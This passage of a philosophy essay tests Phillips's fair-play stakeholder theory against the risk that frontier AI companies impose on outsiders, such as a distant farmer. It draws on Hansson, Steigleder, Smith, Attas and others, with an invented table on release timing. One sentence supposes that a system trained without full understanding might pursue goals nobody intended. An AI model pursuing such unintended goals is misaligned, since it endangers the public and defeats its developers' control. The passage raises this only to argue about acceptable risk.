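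AI companies can argue that they fit the last exception because less careful rivals would build the same systems if they stopped. But Steigleder holds that a practice that permanently imposes such a risk must leave everyone it affects better protected, including the farmer. The company would have to show that its own work lowers her risk, which is hard if that work also makes its rivals hurry. And if several companies are building dangerous systems only because the others are, they could agree to slow down, and the risk is not inevitable as long as that option is open.

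A right against risk may also forbid so much that it rules out ordinary life. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examined two ways to avoid this. The right might apply only above a threshold, or people might be allowed to infringe it if they accept a duty to compensate. Compensation can work for a cracked wall, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

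Probability thresholds also face a problem. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) imagines a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one chamber, and fires it at a sleeping person. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing the person is 1 in 600,000. Anyone may use force to stop the man, but not to stop someone making toast, which also carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. Smith explains the difference by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, something has to go wrong for a toaster to start a fatal fire, but not for the man to pick the loaded revolver.

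Smith's distinction is useful for AI because estimates of the probability of harm vary so widely. A company might train a system it doesn't fully understand, and the system might then pursue goals nobody intended. If one should expect that sort of thing from such training, a low estimate of its probability is a poor excuse.

Smith also discusses David McCarthy's example of a man who can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond exposes one neighbor to a 1-in-1,000 risk, while dumping it in the river exposes each of a million people to a 1-in-a-million risk. A threshold between those two figures would favor the river, although the chance of harming somebody there is about 63 percent if the risks are independent.

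The risks that people face from a global catastrophe are not independent. If the same event threatens 7 billion people with a 2 percent risk each, there is a 98 percent chance that it kills nobody and a 2 percent chance that it kills them all. The average is 140 million deaths, but that is not a possible outcome. Hansson argued that averages are a good guide when good and bad luck balance out over many similar decisions, as with rules about seat belts, but that this cannot happen with a nuclear war.

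These writers disagree about where to draw the line, and nobody has drawn it for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk for frontier AI in terms of actual harms as an unsolved problem. It names the affected public among those who should help solve it, and it calls them stakeholders.

Even so, the permission version fails. Under both Hansson's rule and Steigleder's, a company may not put the farmer in serious danger merely because other people will gain, and Phillips can accept either rule without changing his theory.

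### The ranking version

Phillips does rank contributors first, and he leaves non-stakeholders out of the ranking. Whether this is objectionable depends on what the company is distributing. If it is distributing profits, contracts or influence over working hours, putting a supplier before the farmer seems right. But the farmer has as good a claim as anyone to be safe from the company's actions.

Suppose a lab fears that somebody will use its model to make a pathogen, and has $20 million to spend on the problem. It could install air filters in its offices and stockpile masks for the staff, or pay for work that stops the model from giving dangerous instructions. A manager who applied Phillips's ranking to every claim would buy the filters, but the ranking doesn't cover the farmer's claim not to be killed, just as it didn't cover the claims of the people breathing the fabric factory's fumes.

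Deciding which claim should win requires something outside the theory. Steigleder held that one person's more important right can take priority over another's less important one. For example, you may use somebody's property without permission if that is the only way to save a life. By this standard, the farmer's life comes before a cloud company's revenue and before a customer's wish to have the next model sooner, however much the customer has paid.

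Cases where people could die either way are harder. Hansson described a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would expose 10,000 people nearby to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him in and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thought a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person.

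Hansson's reason for protecting the repairman depends on how concentrated the risk is, not on who has contributed to the company. If the person facing the 90 percent risk were a passing hiker and the 10,000 were the company's employees, the same reason would protect the hiker, so it does not support putting workers before outsiders in general. The repairman's years of work may give him other claims, such as that the company should have trained a second repairman and bought better equipment.

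So the ranking version also fails. Phillips puts the farmer below suppliers when the company is distributing the results of cooperation, which is acceptable. His theory doesn't imply that she ranks below them on matters of life and death, which would be unacceptable.

### The dependence version

The critic describes the theory more accurately here, because outsiders who can neither help nor harm the company do have status only if a contributor cares about them.

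Phillips could reply that a global catastrophe would also kill the company's workers, customers and investors. If the company owes them fairness, it must not get them killed for a small advantage, so the steps it takes to protect them also protect the farmer. This reply doesn't cover disasters that would spare the company's contributors, such as an epidemic confined to southern Africa. It also fails for some disasters that would kill everybody, as an example with invented numbers shows.

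Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and releasing a model now would carry a 2 percent chance of killing everybody almost at once. Each person would therefore lose 0.8 years of life on average. The company's 100 million participants expect medicines from the model to add 3 years to each of their lives, after accounting for the chance of catastrophe. The other 7 billion people get nothing. Delaying the release would cut the risk to 0.5 percent, but many participants would get the medicines too late, so their average gain would fall to 1 year.

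| | Release now | Delay | Never release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that everyone dies | 2% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Each participant's gain | 3 years | 1 year | 0 |
| Average loss from the risk, per person | 0.8 years | 0.2 years | 0 |
| Result for each participant | +2.2 years | +0.8 years | 0 |
| Result for each outsider | −0.8 years | −0.2 years | 0 |

The participants do best if the company releases the model now, although this makes them four times as likely to die in a catastrophe as they would be if it delayed. If the only alternative were no model, they would accept any risk up to 7.5 percent. The managers could explain all of this honestly, get every participant's agreement and share the gains in proportion to contribution. The policy would then be fair to participants, but outsiders would still face a 2 percent risk and get nothing for it. A duty to participants gives managers a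 reason to make the model safer only up to the point where further safety would leave the participants worse off.

Hansson's rules give different results here. Under the simplest one, the release is wrong because participants gain 300 million years of life in total, while everyone together loses about 5.7 billion to the risk. If there were only 100 million outsiders, the total loss would be 160 million years and the same rule would allow the release. The rule requiring each person at risk to gain forbids the release however many outsiders there are.

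The proxy rule could work better than one might expect. A delay would take 1.4 years of life from each participant and give each outsider 0.6 years. Since there are 70 outsiders for every participant, outsiders would gain 42 years for each participant's 1.4. A participant would therefore prefer to wait if she gave a year of a stranger's life just over a thirtieth of the weight she gave a year of her own. But few people reason like this. Most would not be 70 times as concerned about 70 strangers as about one, and someone who needs the medicine for a sick child may give strangers no weight at all.

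The reply that participants would die too works even less well for future people. Suppose a company publishes a model now that anybody can copy, and nobody discovers how to cause a disaster with it until 2090. Most of today's participants will be dead by then, so keeping them safe protects hardly anyone in 2090. If the catastrophe instead happens soon and kills everyone, the people who would have lived in 2090 will never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. Either way, a company that considers only its participants will count the 40 years each of them loses, and will count later generations only if participants care about them.

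A company may have duties to future people even if they aren't its stakeholders. Attas (2004), in *A Moral Stakeholder Theory of the Firm*, argued that if there is a duty to care for future generations, everyone has it, so it can't be a stakeholder duty. He added that a business with more power to affect them may have a greater duty, but because of its power and not its relationships as a firm. The point about power fits AI companies well, because few businesses could do as much harm to people who aren't born yet.

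Even when concern for participants does protect outsiders, it may be the wrong reason to protect them. A bus driver who brakes for a child in the road only because a collision would upset his passengers keeps the child safe but misses the main reason to stop. Phillips can answer that his theory covers what the driver owes his passengers, and that the driver should also stop for the child's sake. If Phillips says this, the farmer's claim not to be killed no longer depends on her power or on anyone's sympathy.

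This answers much of the dependence version, but the farmer is still in an uncomfortable position while the company decides how much risk to take. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, tried to explain what is wrong with that position even if no harm results. One of their cases is from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of the test.

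Maheshwari and Nyholm drew on the republican tradition in political theory, which holds that being free means not living at somebody else's mercy. On this view, an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. They argued that people who impose risks can dominate others in the same way. This happens when the risk-imposers decide without proper checks how much danger other people live with, and those people can't avoid, resist or contest the decision.

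By this standard, even a careful AI company is like the kind master. If it delays a model to improve its safety, the farmer is better off, but only because the company chose to delay. Employees who worry about catastrophe make the company kinder without giving the farmer any control over it. Natural duties don't change this, because somebody still has to judge how much risk is too much, and under Phillips's discourse test only the parties to the company's scheme have a right to be heard.

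In his book, Phillips compared his project to political philosophers' work on how state officials could justify their power. He thought somebody should do the same for the power that managers have in organizations. But the managers of an AI company also have power over people outside it, and his theory doesn't cover how they could justify that power.

Maheshwari and Nyholm object to unchecked power, and society can check power without requiring everybody who creates a risk to answer personally to everybody exposed to it, which would be absurd. A driver endangers pedestrians, but the state can take away his license, and pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits. The farmer would need some institution that she or her government could use against a Californian company. If companies owe support to the institutions around them, as Hargrave and Smith suggest, a company this dangerous could reasonably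 be expected to help create one.

The dependence version therefore shows a gap in the theory, which gives people at risk no say over the risk. The gap would refute the theory if Phillips claimed it was complete, but he has denied that. The gap is still more embarrassing for him than the theory's omission of murder, because the theory is partly meant to determine whom managers should listen to.

### Restoring the justice condition

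Phillips could try to close the gap by restoring Rawls's condition that the scheme be just. If gambling with strangers' lives makes a company unjust enough, the company and its contributors would owe each other nothing under the principle of fairness until the company stopped gambling.

*The Principle of Fairness, Legal Obligation and the Value of Choice* keeps the justice condition and connects it with choice. It argues that most schemes whose rules bind people who had no choice about taking part are too unjust to create obligations. If a mountain club's rules required you to help its members whether or not you had joined, you would owe the club nothing. The farmer's situation is similar, except that the company imposes a danger on her rather than a rule. But the example only shows that the person who had no choice is free of the obligation, not that climbers who joined willingly owe each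 other nothing.

If one wrong is enough to make the whole company unjust, the condition penalizes people who had no part in it. The office cleaners, like the rest of the staff, would lose their claims to fairness because decisions in the research division had endangered strangers. The farmer might lose too, because the company would have no fairness-based reason to listen when its employees speak up for her.

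A narrower condition would avoid this. Pasternak (2017) argued in *Fair Play and Wrongful Benefits* that citizens have no duty of reciprocity for benefits their state produces for them through wrongdoing, such as wrongful immigration policies. Applied to a company, this would cancel only the claims to wrongful gains. In the example with invented numbers, participants would keep their claim to fair pay for their work but have no claim to the extra 1.4 years they get from an immediate release, because those years come at the outsiders' expense.

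This distinction will sometimes be hard to make in practice. If a company's profits come partly from good work and partly from skipping safety tests, it may be impossible to say how much of an engineer's bonus comes from the skipped tests. *Honor Among (the Beneficiaries of) Thieves* (2015) criticizes earlier writers on fair play for treating obligations inside morally problematic schemes as simple or unimportant.

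The narrower condition gives the right result, but natural duties already did so by limiting what a company may do for its contributors. The change mainly affects where a manager finds the limit. That could help, because a manager who knew only Phillips's theory would learn from it that fairness to her staff can't justify risking other people's lives. She would still need an account such as Hansson's to decide when a risk is wrong, and the farmer still wouldn't have a say.

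The other option is to accept that the farmer is not a stakeholder, which is consistent with holding that the company must not put her in serious danger. This does not affect the cleaners' claims and requires no judgment about whether a whole company is just. In practice, however, managers who use Phillips's list to decide whom to include in stakeholder meetings and reports will have no reason to think of her.

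### What the rival accounts cost

Clarkson's risk criterion directly makes the farmer a stakeholder, but it does the same for everyone else a global catastrophe would threaten, so it is open to Phillips's objection that the word becomes empty.

This objection is weaker than it seems, as it was when made against Freeman's definition. Under Clarkson's criterion, a bakery might have a few hundred stakeholders, while a company that could cause human extinction has more than eight billion. The criterion captures this important difference between the companies. It is less useful for deciding where managers should direct their attention, although they could still distinguish between people who face larger and smaller risks.

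Attas raised a more serious difficulty. He set out five conditions that a stakeholder theory must meet to be a real alternative to running companies for their shareholders. It must be an ethical theory, it must pick out a limited group, and it must pick out that group on morally relevant grounds, not by its power. The claims it gives stakeholders must not be ones that people have simply as persons, or ones that they hold against everyone. The farmer's claim seems to fail the last two conditions, because every person has a claim not to be killed, and has it against everyone.

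A defender of Clarkson could say that the farmer's claim is more specific than that. If a hunter fires toward a hiker, everybody has a duty not to shoot her, but only this hunter has to warn her, check whether she is hurt and explain himself, because he fired. The AI company may owe the farmer a warning and a hearing that a bakery doesn't owe her, because the company created the risk. Her claim would then depend on her relationship with the company, even if billions of people have the same relationship with it.

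Attas would probably still refuse to call her a stakeholder, because he requires stakeholders to be a limited group, which rules out theories that include everyone a company might affect. But he was objecting to a definition that includes people "no matter how faintly connected to the firm", and someone with a 2 percent chance of being killed by a company is not faintly connected to it.

Clarkson's account has another problem if it weighs all stakeholders' interests together. The 7 billion outsiders so outnumber the contributors that their interests could decide everything, including how much the company pays its cleaners. The sensible remedy is to limit the farmer's claim to decisions that endanger her. Contributors would then have claims on what the company produces, and people at risk would have claims about safety. This is close to Phillips's theory with natural duties added. The main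 difference, which favors Clarkson's account, is that his managers would have to find out whom they are endangering and consider those people in their decisions.

Attas's own proposal also excludes the farmer, so her exclusion isn't peculiar to fair play. For him, a stakeholder is someone who has much to lose if the firm fails, such as an employee who has spent most of her career there or a supplier with no other customer. The farmer would lose nothing if the AI company went bankrupt, and she might be safer. On his account she has the right not to be harmed, as all persons do, but she isn't a stakeholder. Any theory that reserves stakeholder status for people with special claims will have trouble including her, because her most important claim is one that everybody has.

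Gibson and the writers who rely on human rights avoid this problem by starting from claims that everyone has or from the harm a company does. But a worker who moved across the country because of a manager's hint has the same human rights as the farmer, so these writers can't use those rights to explain why the company owes him something more. They would need to add a theory of what people owe to those who cooperate with them, and Phillips's principle is an obvious candidate.
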